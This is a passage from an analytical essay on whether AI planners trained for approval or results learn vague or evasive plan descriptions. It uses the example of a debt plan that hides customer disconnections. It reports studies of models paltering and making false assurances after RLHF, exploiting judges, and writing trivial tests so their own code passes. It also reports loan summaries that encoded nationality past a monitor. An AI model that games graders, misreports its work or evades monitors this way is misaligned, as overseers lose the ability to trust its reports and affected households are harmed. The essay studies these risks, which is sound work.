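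Deversi and colleagues attribute the weak overall result to mistakes by a few senders, especially 12 cases in which a sender with a 5 said nothing (11 of them in the precise version). When they kept only the 70 per cent of rounds in which senders followed the best strategy, precision reduced the average error by 0.16 points, a significant difference. They formed this explanation after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than a prediction would. It plausibly applies to firms with professional marketers, and perhaps to AI planners with a lot of practice at getting plans approved.

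Receivers also learned to guess lower. In the flexible version, the average guess fell from 32 per cent of the way up the range in the first five rounds to 19 per cent in the last five. In the precise version, it fell from 38 to 27 per cent. But receivers still guessed too high in the final rounds, even though they had seen the truth after every earlier round.

### Silence, company and second attributes

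Most reviewers get much less feedback than that. A manager who approves a debt plan may hear how it went only if somebody complains. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found that without repeated feedback many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence. Senders disclosed good numbers and withheld bad ones, and the senders' beliefs about what receivers would guess were accurate on average. Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, found that disclosure was nearly complete when people received feedback and also took turns as sender and receiver. This suggests that a reviewer might learn from writing a few evasive plans.

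Adding a second reviewer may not help much. In *Naivety about hidden information*, Montero and Sheth (2019) paired receivers and let some pairs chat for up to a minute before each person guessed. Others played the game as customers of a restaurant whose owner could display its hygiene rating or leave it off the door. Neither the chat nor the restaurant setting made receivers significantly more suspicious when information was withheld.

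A plan description also differs from the basic game in having many attributes, so the planner can disclose some and omit others. This ought to help the reviewer. If a firm sells in Boston and New York but its presentation covers only New York, investors can reasonably wonder about Boston.

Farina and Leccese tested this by giving senders either one or two secret numbers from 1 to 5. Senders with two could reveal both, one or neither. In theory, a sender who reveals only one must be hiding a 1. Senders with two numbers seem to have worried that receivers would make a similar inference, because they disclosed 1s and 2s about twice as often as senders with one number (33.4 per cent of the time against 16.5). They said they expected receivers to be more suspicious of a missing number when the other was disclosed.

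Receivers' guesses about undisclosed numbers stayed close to 3, the average of the five possible numbers, whether there was one secret or two. The manager who reads exact dates for the reminder letters but nothing definite about what follows is in the same position, and these results give little reason to expect the manager to become suspicious of the contrast.

The experiment is somewhat reassuring about planners, since senders disclosed more merely because they expected suspicion. But participants got no feedback on their earnings until the end. A planner trained on thousands of reviewers' verdicts could learn that reviewers were not suspicious of what it left out.

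### When the worst case is unwelcome

The receivers in these games were paid for accuracy and had no other reason to prefer one answer to another. But a manager with a backlog of unpaid bills would like the plan to be fine. Hagenbach and Saucet studied what happens to scepticism when the receiver has a stake in the conclusion.

In two of the four treatments, the secret was the receiver's own rank in an IQ test, and in the other two it was a meaningless rank. The sender saw the rank and could send a vague but true message. Receivers always earned more for a guess closer to the truth. In one of the IQ treatments, the sender gained if the receiver guessed a good rank, so a sceptical receiver would read "in the top four" as "fourth".

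Receivers were significantly less sceptical when scepticism implied that they ranked low in intelligence than when the same reasoning implied a low but meaningless rank. The worse the implied rank, the less often they drew the conclusion. When the sender's incentives were reversed, so that scepticism implied a flattering rank, receivers reasoned about as well as they did with meaningless ranks. They were therefore able to make the inference about their own intelligence, but made it less often when they disliked the answer.

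The experiment involved vanity about an IQ test, and it does not show that a manager's wish for a project to go ahead has an equally large effect. Scepticism is also more inconvenient for a manager than it was for the receivers, who only had to write down a lower number. A sceptical manager has to send the plan back and leave the bills unpaid for another week, which seems likely to make the charitable reading more tempting.

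### A result in favour of vagueness

*Communication-Enhancing Vagueness* (Wood, 2022) appears to reach the opposite conclusion from *Spin Doctors*. Like *Spin Doctors*, it compared a game that allowed only precise messages with one that also allowed imprecise messages. When imprecise messages were allowed, senders were more accurate in aggregate and receivers trusted them more. In Wood's model, this happens because players have limited rationality, especially when some senders are moderately honest.

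Senders could lie in Wood's game but not in *Spin Doctors*. In Wood's game, a sender who was unwilling to state a bad number exactly could falsely state a better one, and a vague but true message is an improvement on that lie. In *Spin Doctors*, vagueness could only replace an exact truth or silence.

Vagueness that replaces a lie can still mislead. *Lying Aversion and Vague Communication* (Sun and Papadokonstantaki, 2023) found that participants used vague messages to stay consistent with the truth while taking advantage of the imprecision. Together, the results suggest that it matters to a plan reviewer what the planner would write if it couldn't be vague. If it would promise "no disconnections" and then disconnect people, it is better to let it write "appropriate steps", because the manager can at least ask what that phrase means. If false statements are easy to catch, Deversi and colleagues'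 game is the closer match, and precision is more useful.

Deversi and colleagues themselves add that forcing an exact figure out of an uncertain sender would leave the receiver overconfident.

### Where plan review departs from the game

Planners are often uncertain about later steps, and this weakens unravelling even when the manager reasons perfectly. Suppose that in the game with scores from 0 to 5, where planners state the exact score or say nothing, half of them don't know their score and can't prove that they don't. Planners with a 0 or 1 then benefit from staying silent too. Three quarters of the silent planners don't know their score and average 2.5, while the other quarter are hiding a 0 or 1 and average 0.5. The manager's best guess about a silent planner is therefore 2. A planner with a 3 still speaks up, a planner with a 2 is indifferent, and the manager overestimates silent planners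 with a 0 or 1.

Hagenbach and Saucet cite two experiments that support this, in which unravelling failed more often when the sender was less likely to be informed. A planner that has already decided can hide it by saying "It depends on the replies", because this is often true of planners that haven't. But even an undecided planner can name its options, so a manager can still be suspicious when they are missing.

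A plan may also have gaps for the innocent reason that filling them takes effort. As Farina and Leccese note, theorists showed in the early 1980s that senders won't disclose everything when disclosure is costly. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) models frictions in disclosure as a random cost or benefit that only the sender observes, and shows that uncertainty about it can lead firms to disclose bad news as well as good. A manager who receives a short plan likewise can't tell whether a detail is missing because it would have taken too much work to include or because it would have looked bad.

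This excuse is weaker for an AI planner than for a busy employee, because a language model can write ten pages about debt recovery in a minute or two. Deciding in advance how to treat each of 40,000 households would take more work, but the planner could say in a few words whether the plan includes disconnection.

The most serious difference between laboratory messages and plans is that a laboratory message lets the receiver see the worst case. Anyone who reads "2 to 5" can see the 2, and in Farina and Leccese's game the words "No message" appeared on the screen in place of a hidden number. The phrase "appropriate steps" doesn't show the worst steps it could cover. A sceptical manager has to work out what those are before assuming them, and may not think of anything worse than workplace phone calls.

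*Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) studies receivers who cannot imagine some of the possibilities. In its model, a buyer is unaware of some of the costs a supplier might have. A supplier with unexpectedly high costs may benefit from telling the buyer that such costs exist. A supplier with unexpectedly low costs never does, because the buyer would demand a lower price. The buyer can't suspect the supplier of hiding low costs that the buyer has never thought of, just as a manager who has never heard of home ventilators can't be suspicious about them.

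### Language models as senders and receivers

A language model reviewer may at least have been trained on text about unravelling. Several experiments from 2026 gave models the role of sender or receiver.

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, gave eight models the sender's role in a game where messages are free and nobody can check them. Each model saw a number between 0 and 1 and had an incentive to get the receiver to act on a slightly higher one. In theory, the sender should be vague and reveal only which of a few intervals contains the number, with coarser intervals as the two sides' interests diverge. The models instead reported the number plus the difference between it and the one they were meant to steer the receiver toward. A receiver who knows that difference can subtract it, so the models gained nothing by exaggerating.

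The reasoning models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, could be strategically vague when prompted. When told how many intervals the theory called for, they named a correct interval in between 20 and 99 per cent of messages, while the other models almost never did. This is mildly reassuring about unprompted vagueness, but the models could freely state a false number, which a planner whose claims are checked can't do.

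*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) tested a setting closer to plan review. Five models took turns as sender and receiver in simulated job applications, insurance claims and used-car sales, each with 12 or 24 attributes. The receiver could pay to check some claims. In a variant where the receiver automatically saw the truth about any attribute the sender disclosed, the sender largely stopped fabricating and instead left out unfavourable attributes.

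The receivers seem poorly prepared for omissions. Mahmud and colleagues measured "pessimism", or how far below its ordinary average a receiver rates an omitted attribute. With 24 attributes, senders left out at least half of what mattered to them, by weight, yet Kimi K2 Thinking, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini had pessimism scores between −0.02 and 0. They filled the gaps with roughly average values, as naive human receivers do. Some omissions were innocent, because senders were penalized for each claim and sometimes wanted the receiver to be accurate. The models are older than today's leading ones, so a current reviewer may do better.

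In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), models haggled over groceries, and in some rounds only one side knew the other's limit price. A judge model rated the informed side's honesty between 1.0 and 1.3 out of 4, where 1 means "misleading but technically true". It rated the uninformed side as mildly credulous. Even so, the uninformed side got the better deals, partly because it opened with aggressive offers based on its prior expectations. A model that sounds trusting may thus still act on its own estimate, although a reviewer who can only answer yes or no has less room to do so.

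More recent models can be suspicious, but sometimes of the wrong thing. *Four Bridges* (2026) describes a multi-agent game in which one player knows which room is deadly. When that player gave honest warnings, Claude Opus 5 expressed scepticism in 84 per cent of cases and Claude Fable 5 in 76 per cent. Across all models, 44 per cent of the sceptical players entered the deadly room, compared with 21 per cent of the others. Mahmud and colleagues saw a similar mismatch in GPT-5 mini, which was the receiver most prone to reject true claims but, with 12 attributes, marked omitted ones down only slightly. Unravelling depends instead on the receiver believing claims it can check and being suspicious of what the sender leaves out.

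## Does training for approval alone make descriptions vaguer?

Reviewers who don't suspect the worst about an omission are unlikely to rate a description lower for it. If a developer trains the planner on their ratings, the planner may learn to leave things out. To isolate this approval pressure, suppose the planner's reward depends only on the reviewer's rating of the description. Developers often reward real systems for results too, which is a separate pressure.

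### Why ratings could push either way

In a common training method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, a model writes several answers to the same request and a grader scores each one. Training then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose a planner writes eight descriptions of the debt plan. Six mention disconnection and score 4 out of 10, while two say "appropriate steps" instead and score 8. The average is 5 and the standard deviation is about 1.7. The method subtracts the average from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation, so each vague description gets a push of +1.7 and each frank one gets −0.6. After many such updates, the planner could routinely write "appropriate steps".

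But reviewers also like detail. Suppose each concrete detail earns one point for thoroughness and each detail that the manager objects to loses ten. If the manager objects to the wording of the reminder letter 2 per cent of the time, including it gains 0.8 points on average. If the manager objects to disconnection 60 per cent of the time, mentioning it loses 5 points on average. The planner scores highest by being exact about the letter and silent about disconnection. The pressures toward detail and vagueness can therefore act on different parts of the same description, so they don't have to cancel out.

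A promise of "no disconnections" would score better still, since it is a concrete detail that this manager likes. If training rewards only approval, the promise carries no penalty, because nobody scores the planner on the money recovered. Approval alone may therefore favour a mild, specific plan, or a false promise of one. Vagueness has the advantage when a specific promise is risky. For example, the planner may be under strict orders to write nothing false when it cannot predict what the executor will do, or the reviewers may disagree. If one manager objects to disconnections and a colleague in finance objects to ruling them out, both may approve "appropriate steps".

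### Machine Bullshit

The best-known measurements of how training for approval affects misleading language come from chat assistants. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. They took the word "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech produced with indifference to the truth, and they measured four forms of it:

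- Paltering, in their example, is praising a fund's past returns while omitting its high risks.
- Weasel words are vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement, such as "studies suggest our product may help".
- Empty rhetoric is fluent language that adds no substance.
- Unverified claims are confident assertions without evidence.

Their Marketplace test has 1,200 shopping scenarios. Each product has eight attributes, and the assistant sees some or all of them, while the customer sees only the price. For part of the study, the researchers took the cheapest of three products and varied what the assistant knew about the feature the customer wanted. The assistant knew that the product had the feature, knew that it lacked it, or had no information about it. With three versions of each scenario, there were 3,600 in total.

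The second test, BullshitEval, gives a model 100 roles, such as selling a used car with engine misfires. Each role comes with four kinds of background information and six kinds of question, which makes 2,400 scenarios. A third test covers political questions.

Liang and colleagues compared two small, old models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after RLHF, using o3-mini to label the answers. People given the same task barely agreed with one another, although o3-mini matched their majority verdict 70 to 90 per cent of the time.

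After training, more than 80 per cent of answers in the Marketplace test got the top satisfaction rating. All four forms of bullshit also became more common. The researchers then estimated how much worse or better customers' decisions turned out when an answer contained each form, holding the other three constant:

| Form | Reported increase after RLHF | Effect on customer's outcome before RLHF | Effect after RLHF |
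|---|---|---|---|
| Paltering | 57.8% | −0.49 | −0.89 |
| Unverified claims | 55.6% | −0.58 | −0.53 |
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8% | +0.11 | +0.08 |
| Weasel words | 26.8% | −0.15 | +0.04 |

Paltering grew the most, and the harm associated with it nearly doubled. Weasel words also became more common but were no longer associated with worse decisions. These results come from a regression on the answers the models happened to give, so they can't prove that the wording caused the bad purchases. They do suggest that reviewers should worry less about "may" and "in some cases" than about confident lists of selected true statements.

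On BullshitEval, each form rose by only about 7 to 10 per cent. The size of the effect evidently depends a lot on the setting, and Marketplace is close to the setting where the models received their feedback.

The answers about the feature itself became firmer after training. When Llama-3-8b had no information about the feature, the share of answers that admitted uncertainty fell from 62.3 per cent to 9.7, and the share claiming that the product had it rose from 20.9 per cent to 84.5. When the model had information that the product lacked the feature, the share claiming otherwise rose from 11.8 per cent to 67.9.

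Llama-3-8b had learned the equivalent of promising "no disconnections" whatever the executor might do, as expected when training rewards approval and false promises carry no penalty. Liang and colleagues found that the models' claims had become less connected to the probabilities they assigned internally, though the models hadn't become confused about the facts. An index of this, which runs from 0 (claims track beliefs, or systematically invert them) to 1 (claims ignore beliefs), rose from 0.38 to 0.67.

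The political opinion questions resemble the case of the two managers who disagree, since almost any firm answer will annoy somebody. Weasel words were the most common form in the answers. Among five larger models, the share of answers containing them ranged from 36 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 83 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. RLHF also increased weasel words on this test more than any other form, by 9.8 per cent, compared with 4.1 per cent for paltering.

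Liang and colleagues' project page for *Machine Bullshit* (2025) attributes the problem to people implicitly predicting how things will turn out when they give feedback, which rewards a model for making that prediction rosier. The proposed remedy is to simulate the outcome and show it to raters before they judge. Anyone who approves a plan in advance must also predict its outcome, as the original raters did.

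### Graders that prefer vague answers

Human ratings are expensive, so developers often train on ratings from another model instead. This may be a reward model, which is trained to predict people's preferences, or a general language model acting as a judge. If the grader gives vague text higher scores, training can make the planner's descriptions vaguer even when its plans contain nothing to conceal.

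Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested this by having a model rewrite answers so that they differed mainly in one feature, such as length or vagueness. In one of their examples, the specific answer explains that exercise reduces visceral fat and therefore the risk of diabetes, while the vague one lists broad benefits such as better health and well-being. The vagueness test used 100 questions, most of them human-written questions about language technology, and kept the two answers about equally long.

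Four reward models' preferences differed from those of the majority of human raters on more than half of the vagueness pairs, and the models favoured the vague answer much more often than people did. Three general models used as judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also favoured vague answers more than people did. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters penalise vague statements less in reward models' training data because such statements are harder to prove wrong.

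This is the most direct evidence that a grader can reward vagueness itself, but the questions had no awkward answers to conceal. The bias can be partly corrected. When the researchers trained reward models on extra pairs in which the vaguer answer was rejected, the models' disagreement with people about vagueness fell by 22.8 per cent, with almost no change in their scores on a general benchmark.

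### Answers with nothing in them

Training can exploit a grader's weakness much more than a comparison of two reasonable answers would suggest. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe a model that was learning to answer reasoning questions. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, had the correct answer and only had to decide whether the model's response matched it. The judge kept marking responses correct even after they had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) and consisted of openers such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step", with no solution after them.

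Zhao and colleagues then gave ten empty responses of this kind, some of them a single punctuation mark, to several judges. On one general test set, Llama3-70B accepted them 66 per cent of the time on average and Qwen2.5-72B accepted them 51 per cent of the time. GPT-4o accepted 10 per cent, while o1 and Claude 4 each accepted less than 1 per cent. The researchers also retrained a judge on 20,000 first sentences cut from longer solutions and labelled as wrong, which reduced its error rate on such responses to nearly zero.

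Training with the stronger judges would probably not have collapsed in this way. A plan reviewer has a harder job than any of those judges, though, because there is no correct plan to compare the description with.

Some judge models favour particular words. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system, run for several months, in which one model repeatedly rewrote the instructions for another that reviewed contracts, keeping the versions that scored well. A judge model compared the reviewing model's reasons with those of human experts and gave a lot of weight to certain keywords. The rewritten instructions came to require that every rationale begin with a standard preamble full of those keywords. The pass rate rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the system was no better at finding defects.

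In this case, selecting among written instructions was enough, without any change to a model's weights. Approval pressure can therefore arise whenever a company keeps whichever prompt gets the most plans approved. An electricity company's planner might learn in the same way that "proportionate", "customer-centred" and "in line with policy" help plans pass review, and add them to every proposal without changing what it permits.

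Wahi also found that a judge overrated code that would fail only when it ran. The judge praised one program's conventional naming and rated its robustness 4 out of 5, although the program never released its memory and would eventually crash. A human expert rated it 1. Code and plans both describe things that have not yet happened, and a tidy appearance may distract a judge from the consequences of either.

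### Why length is not specificity

Model judges often favour longer answers, so training for their approval might lead models to fill gaps in their descriptions. In *RLAR*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two models on mathematics, programming, translation and conversation, using several sources of reward. They report that outputs were 30 per cent longer with GPT-5 as the judge than with rewards based partly on fixed rules. But the average lengths they list imply that outputs were 43 per cent longer for Llama-3.1-8B and 48 per cent longer for Qwen3-8B than with their own partly rule-based system.

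Whether approval training lengthens a description seems to depend on the grader. Four other learned reward models, each tried on both models, made outputs shorter than the untrained model's in six of the eight cases.

Extra detail may still leave the executor just as free. A description is specific to the extent that it rules out ways of carrying out the plan. The two words "no disconnections" rule out every way that involves a disconnection. Three pages on the letter's typeface, the call centre's opening hours and the format of the weekly report rule out none of the harmful ways. A judge that counts details would prefer the three pages, and so might a manager who takes their thoroughness as a sign that the planner has thought of everything.

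### Training on plans

The closest thing to a test on plan descriptions is *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, in which Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write research plans. Nobody carried out the plans, so the reward came from approval alone.

The grader was a frozen copy of the original model. For each research goal, it had a list of ten requirements taken from a published paper, and the planner could not see this list. The grader counted a requirement as satisfied only if the relevant part of the plan violated none of seven general guidelines, one of which required a detailed and specific solution. In early runs the plans became much longer, so the researchers penalised any plan over 750 words.

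Lack of specificity was the most common fault at the start, and training reduced it. After about 140 steps, the original model's scores for the plans were still rising, but those from Claude 4 Sonnet, a stronger grader whose scores did not count towards the reward, had stopped rising. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which Goel and colleagues think may have inflated the weaker grader's scores. They therefore used the version from step 100.

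Machine-learning experts then compared that version's plans with the original model's. They preferred the trained model's plans 70 per cent of the time, and thought them sounder and better at meeting the requirements. But they judged the trained model's plan clearer to execute in only 43.7 per cent of comparisons, and more feasible in 36.4 per cent.

Approval training therefore doesn't have to make plans vaguer, and can make them more specific, at least for a while, if the grader checks each important point for specificity. When the researchers trained a smaller model with a grader that checked only whether each requirement had been addressed, its plans satisfied 19.8 per cent of requirements under the full standard, compared with 29.7 per cent when the grader also applied the guidelines. A debt plan could similarly "address" vulnerable customers by mentioning them without saying whether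 they keep their electricity.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *PaperGym*, point out another weakness in this kind of training. Existing methods often draw the research question and the grading criteria from the same material, so a plan can earn reward by paraphrasing the question. The electricity company's sentence is close to a paraphrase. The company asked for action on unpaid bills, and the planner offered "appropriate steps" to recover them. Wang and colleagues instead take the question from a paper's goal and background and the criteria from its methods and experiments, so a plan has to add something to score well. They report that 3.7 per cent of their criteria leak into the question, compared with 11.9 to 34.1 per cent in existing datasets.

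None of these research planners had a harmful option it could benefit from leaving out. The results show how approval pressure affects ordinary vagueness, but it may affect concealment differently.

### Should a planner want approval?

Some alignment researchers argue that the arrangement is unwise if it produces a planner whose goal is a high rating. They don't object to every use of ratings in training, since such training may produce a planner with a different goal.

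If a planner wants vulnerable households to be safe and notices that the medical register is out of date, it has a reason to tell the manager. A planner that instead wants the manager to judge the plan safe for those households has a reason to find wording that keeps the manager from thinking about the register. The better this planner is at searching, the more mistakes in the manager's judgment it will find to exploit. A more careful manager helps only until the planner finds a mistake that the manager still makes. On this argument, it makes little sense to build a system that tries to fool its own grader and then spend effort on making the grader harder to fool.

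The argument is strongest when the planner writes free text, because a planner has far more ways to mislead in three paragraphs than by ticking one of three boxes.

The main reply is that developers would also have to rely on human judgment to teach the second planner to care about households. If they praised plans in training that only looked safe, the planner could come to care about something slightly different from safety, such as an absence of complaints, and pursue that just as hard. On this view, the error would occur in teaching values instead of grading plans, and it isn't obvious which error would be larger. A grader also only has to be good enough that this particular planner can't exploit its mistakes.

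Supporters of the original argument answer that a planner's values can be somewhat inaccurate without disaster, because a planner that cares about households isn't searching for flaws in its own concern for them. Critics doubt this, because a planner with a subtly wrong goal won't see the results as a flaw. The two sides disagree about how bad a small error in a planner's values would be compared with a small error in a grader. The experiments with chat assistants and research plans don't measure that.

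The critics concede that a grader who sees only a finished plan, like the manager who approved "appropriate steps", is especially easy to fool. They would also show the grader the reasoning behind the plan, and perhaps the planner's training history.

### What this predicts for plan descriptions

A planner trained only for approval should write what its graders reward, so how vague it is will depend on the graders. If the judge favours length, the descriptions should get longer until someone sets a limit. If the judge checks each consequential choice, the descriptions should become more specific about those choices. If the judge checks only whether a topic comes up, the planner has reason to mention the topic without giving details.

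The answer also depends heavily on whether graders detect false statements. When they can't, the Marketplace results suggest that a planner is more likely to give a false assurance than a vague phrase. If graders catch falsehoods but overlook omissions, a planner can still gain by leaving out whatever would draw an objection. It may then describe the letters in detail and disconnection only briefly. I am less confident of this because the chat experiments did not penalise false claims.

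In Mahmud and colleagues' game, the models acting as senders switched from fabricating information to omitting it once the receiver could see the truth about whatever they disclosed. But they were responding to the rules of the game, and nobody had trained them on the receiver's approval.

Approval pressure can lead the planner to write a description that permits either disconnecting customers or sending them a second reminder. Once the manager has accepted the description, that pressure gives the planner no reason to prefer disconnection to a reminder. Which one the customers get depends on the executor's goal.

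## Does rewarding results teach a planner to leave room for execution?

Few companies would train a planner on approval alone, because an approved plan that recovers no money is useless to them. Suppose the electricity company also rewards its planner for the money the executor collects. This outcome pressure makes the planner's reward depend on how the executor makes the choices the plan leaves open.

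### Approval plus results

A simple version of the planner's reward is

approval + w × recovery

Approval is 1 if the manager accepts the description and 0 otherwise, recovery is the share of the debt the executor collects, and w is the weight the company gives to results. Nobody executes a rejected plan, so a rejected description receives no reward.

Take the earlier example with ten refinements and an executor that maximises recovery. Suppose the manager would approve either "appropriate steps" or a version that rules out disconnections and workplace calls, but would reject a plan that spelled out the disconnections:

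| Description | Recovery | Reward if w = 0 | Reward if w = 1 | Reward if w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Appropriate steps" | 70% | 1 | 1.7 | 8 |
| The same, with no disconnections or workplace calls | 40% | 1 | 1.4 | 5 |
| Disconnection after two reminders | Rejected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The loose description scores 0.3w more than the harmless one, so it wins at any positive weight and ties at zero. The reward formula has no term for vagueness or harm. Loose wording scores higher because it gets both the manager's approval and the 70 per cent recovery. Even an executor that chose among the ten refinements at random would recover 44.5 per cent on average, enough to keep the loose description slightly ahead.

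A tiny weight can be enough, because Group Relative Policy Optimization subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the spread within the group. If a group contains four loose and four harmless descriptions and the manager approves all eight, the loose ones get a normalized score of +1 and the harmless ones −1, whether w is 1 or 0.001. In practice the manager's verdicts would also vary, and that variation would overwhelm the effect of a very small weight.

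A suspicious manager can offset the pressure, but not when w is large enough. If the manager rejects 30 per cent of loose descriptions and no harmless ones, the harmless description earns more when w is 1 (1.40, against an average of 1.19 for the loose one). When w is 10, the loose description still earns more (an average of 5.6, against 5.0).

Developers already use rewards of this kind. *E³-Orch* (2026) trains a model that plans tasks and delegates them to others, rewarding it for task performance, low cost and complete plans. But a plan counts as complete if it is well formed and executable, so a phrase like "appropriate steps" could qualify if the executor knew how to act on it.

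Adding results to the reward can change what a planner learns, because the plans judges like are not reliably the ones that work. In a simulated household, *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4's best-rated type of plan succeeded 64 per cent of the time, while a lower-rated type succeeded 91 per cent. Across individual tasks, the correlation between judged quality and success was never stronger than 0.181.

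### The test-writing experiment

The closest experiment to the debt example is in *MONA*, from Google DeepMind. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) had a language model write tests for a program and then write the program. The tests correspond to the plan description, since they specify in advance what the program must do, and writing the program corresponds to execution.

The model was Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is small and now old. The training set had 649 short Python problems. For each one, the model wrote ten tests, each pairing an input with the output that a correct program should give. A fixed copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash then gave each test 1 point if its input was valid and its output correct, and 0.3 points if only one was. This score did not reflect whether the tests covered the whole problem. Next, the model wrote a program. The program's score was the fraction of the model's own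 tests that it passed, minus 0.002 for each character of code. The test score had a tenth of the weight of the program score, which corresponds to a w of 10 in the debt example.

The researchers trained the model in two ways, using the same scores. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the program's score also reinforced the tests that came before it. Under their own method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), only the judge's score reinforced the tests and only the program's score reinforced the program. This is like setting w to zero for the planner while still rewarding the executor for results. The approval is "non-myopic" because a judge may reward a step that looks useful for later, as long as the judge doesn't wait to see how it turns out.

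Each method had ten runs with different random seeds. Gemini was already good at such problems, so to leave room for improvement in training, the prompt told it that it was a "bad programmer" and should write an incorrect solution.

After 300 to 400 training steps, both versions made fewer obvious mistakes, but the ordinary version already tended to write narrower tests. In a problem about capitalising the first and last letter of every word, it tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA version also tested whole sentences.

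After about 500 steps, the ordinary version typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting numbers, it checked ten times that the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 came out unchanged, and its program returned any list as it was. The MONA version wrote a program that sorted the list. The length penalty probably contributed to the ordinary version's failure to sort, although sorting takes only eight more characters than returning the list unchanged, a penalty of 0.016 points.

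Ordinary training earned more reward than MONA, but its programs did worse on the held-out tests that the researchers had prepared for each problem.

The result depended partly on the model's tendency to exploit the scoring. In early versions of the experiment it hardly ever did so, and ordinary training produced safe behaviour too.

### Correct tests that leave the program open

Ten copies of the sorted-list test would be passed by a program that sorts, one that returns its input unchanged, and one that always returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, but only the program that sorts would pass a varied set of tests. Ordinary training therefore gave the model more latitude, and it could do so without making any test false.

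Nobody had asked the model to do this. The prompt told it to write tests without any reasoning, so it wrote down no scheme for making the next step easier. The MONA version received the same request for an incorrect solution and learned to program competently, so that request alone does not explain the cheating. The two versions differed in whether the program's score reinforced the tests.

The trivial tests don't quite fit the definition of strategic vagueness, because the judge had no objection to varied tests. The model stopped writing varied tests because they made the next step harder. The debt planner has that reason to be vague, and it also has a judge that could object to the specifics.

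Vague wording in a plan can also raise the planner's reward, but less directly than easy tests raised the program's score. The tests determined that score, so making them easier was enough to raise it. The phrase "appropriate steps" doesn't change how the company counts the money it recovers, so it helps only by permitting a method that recovers more. The plan would work more like the tests if the company rewarded the executor for complying with it, since vaguer plans are easier to comply with.

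Gaps in prose are also harder to spot. A computer can check whether a program passes a test, and a person who saw the same test ten times would know that something was wrong. Nobody can test a phrase like "appropriate steps" by running a program, and it looks like ordinary business writing. However, a manager can reject a plan, while the judge in the experiment could only give a low score, which had little weight compared with the program's score.

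*Think-with-Rubrics*, by Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), reports a less worrying result from an experiment closer to prose. A model listed criteria for a good answer, wrote the answer and earned part of its reward for meeting those criteria. To discourage the model from writing just a few trivial criteria, the researchers added a reward that peaked at ten criteria and fell to zero at five or fifteen. Training with only the model's own criteria worked at least as well as training with only a reference list. So a model that sets its own standard doesn't always lower it. But the training took only about 90 steps, and the added reward depended on the number of criteria, not on how demanding they were.

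Rewarding a model for descriptions that pass a truth check can make them weaker, even when no execution follows. *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) trained models to write formal specifications, which are precise statements of what a program does that a computer can try to prove. When the models earned reward only for valid syntax and successful proofs, more of their specifications passed, but the specifications became weaker because the models left out clauses the computer could not prove. An extra reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference version stopped the decline.

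The training method in *SpecRL* (2026) gives no reward to specifications that promise nothing, since these could otherwise outscore a meaningful attempt that failed the proof. Setting w to zero would not solve this problem for the debt planner, which would still have a reason to promise very little if the manager rewarded it for never being wrong.

### Why a separate executor is not enough

A company might have a different system carry out the plans, so that the planner cannot rely on its own later choices. A second experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, on loan applications, suggests that this may not help.

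In the experiment, a model summarised each application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant from the summary alone. The researchers had invented the data so that using nationality would raise the score. In all five runs of ordinary training, the summaries came to convey nationality indirectly, although a monitor found almost no mention of it. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, this model's score fell sharply, while the MONA version's did not. The drop showed that the ordinarily trained model's decisions depended on nationality.

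They then changed the source of MONA's approval by giving each summary to a frozen model, one that training did not alter, and scoring the summary by that model's resulting decision. The problem returned. The model in training learned which summaries would steer the frozen model towards the rewarded decision, even though the frozen model gained nothing from it.

A planner could learn to steer a debt collector in the same way. Suppose an executor disconnects people when it reads "appropriate steps" but only sends letters when it reads "reasonable steps". A planner rewarded for recovering debt would tend to write "appropriate steps", and neither system would need to understand why this worked.

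Training the two parts together can strengthen the effect. Early in ordinary training on the loan task, the model's summaries also worked on the frozen model, so they needed little coordination with the model's own later decision. As training continued, the model got better at using its own summaries, but some of that gain made them work less well on the frozen model.

Current systems use both arrangements. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), the Chinese lab Moonshot trained the delegating part of Kimi K2.5 in two stages, first with its helper models frozen and then jointly with them. That doesn't mean Kimi K2.5 learned to steer its helpers in this way.

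Farquhar and colleagues conclude that reviewers should approve a plan based on whether it seems good to them, not on its observed results. They consider approval safest when it rests on the reviewer's prediction of how useful a step will be. At the other extreme, the reviewer watches the whole plan play out and scores the result, which makes MONA the same as ordinary training.

Their position conflicts with that of Liang and colleagues, who proposed showing raters a simulated outcome. That can correct an overly optimistic guess, but it also rewards a planner for whatever makes the simulated outcome look good. The electricity manager might see the recovery figures in the simulation and still not learn about the household with the ventilator.

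### When the executor needs instructions

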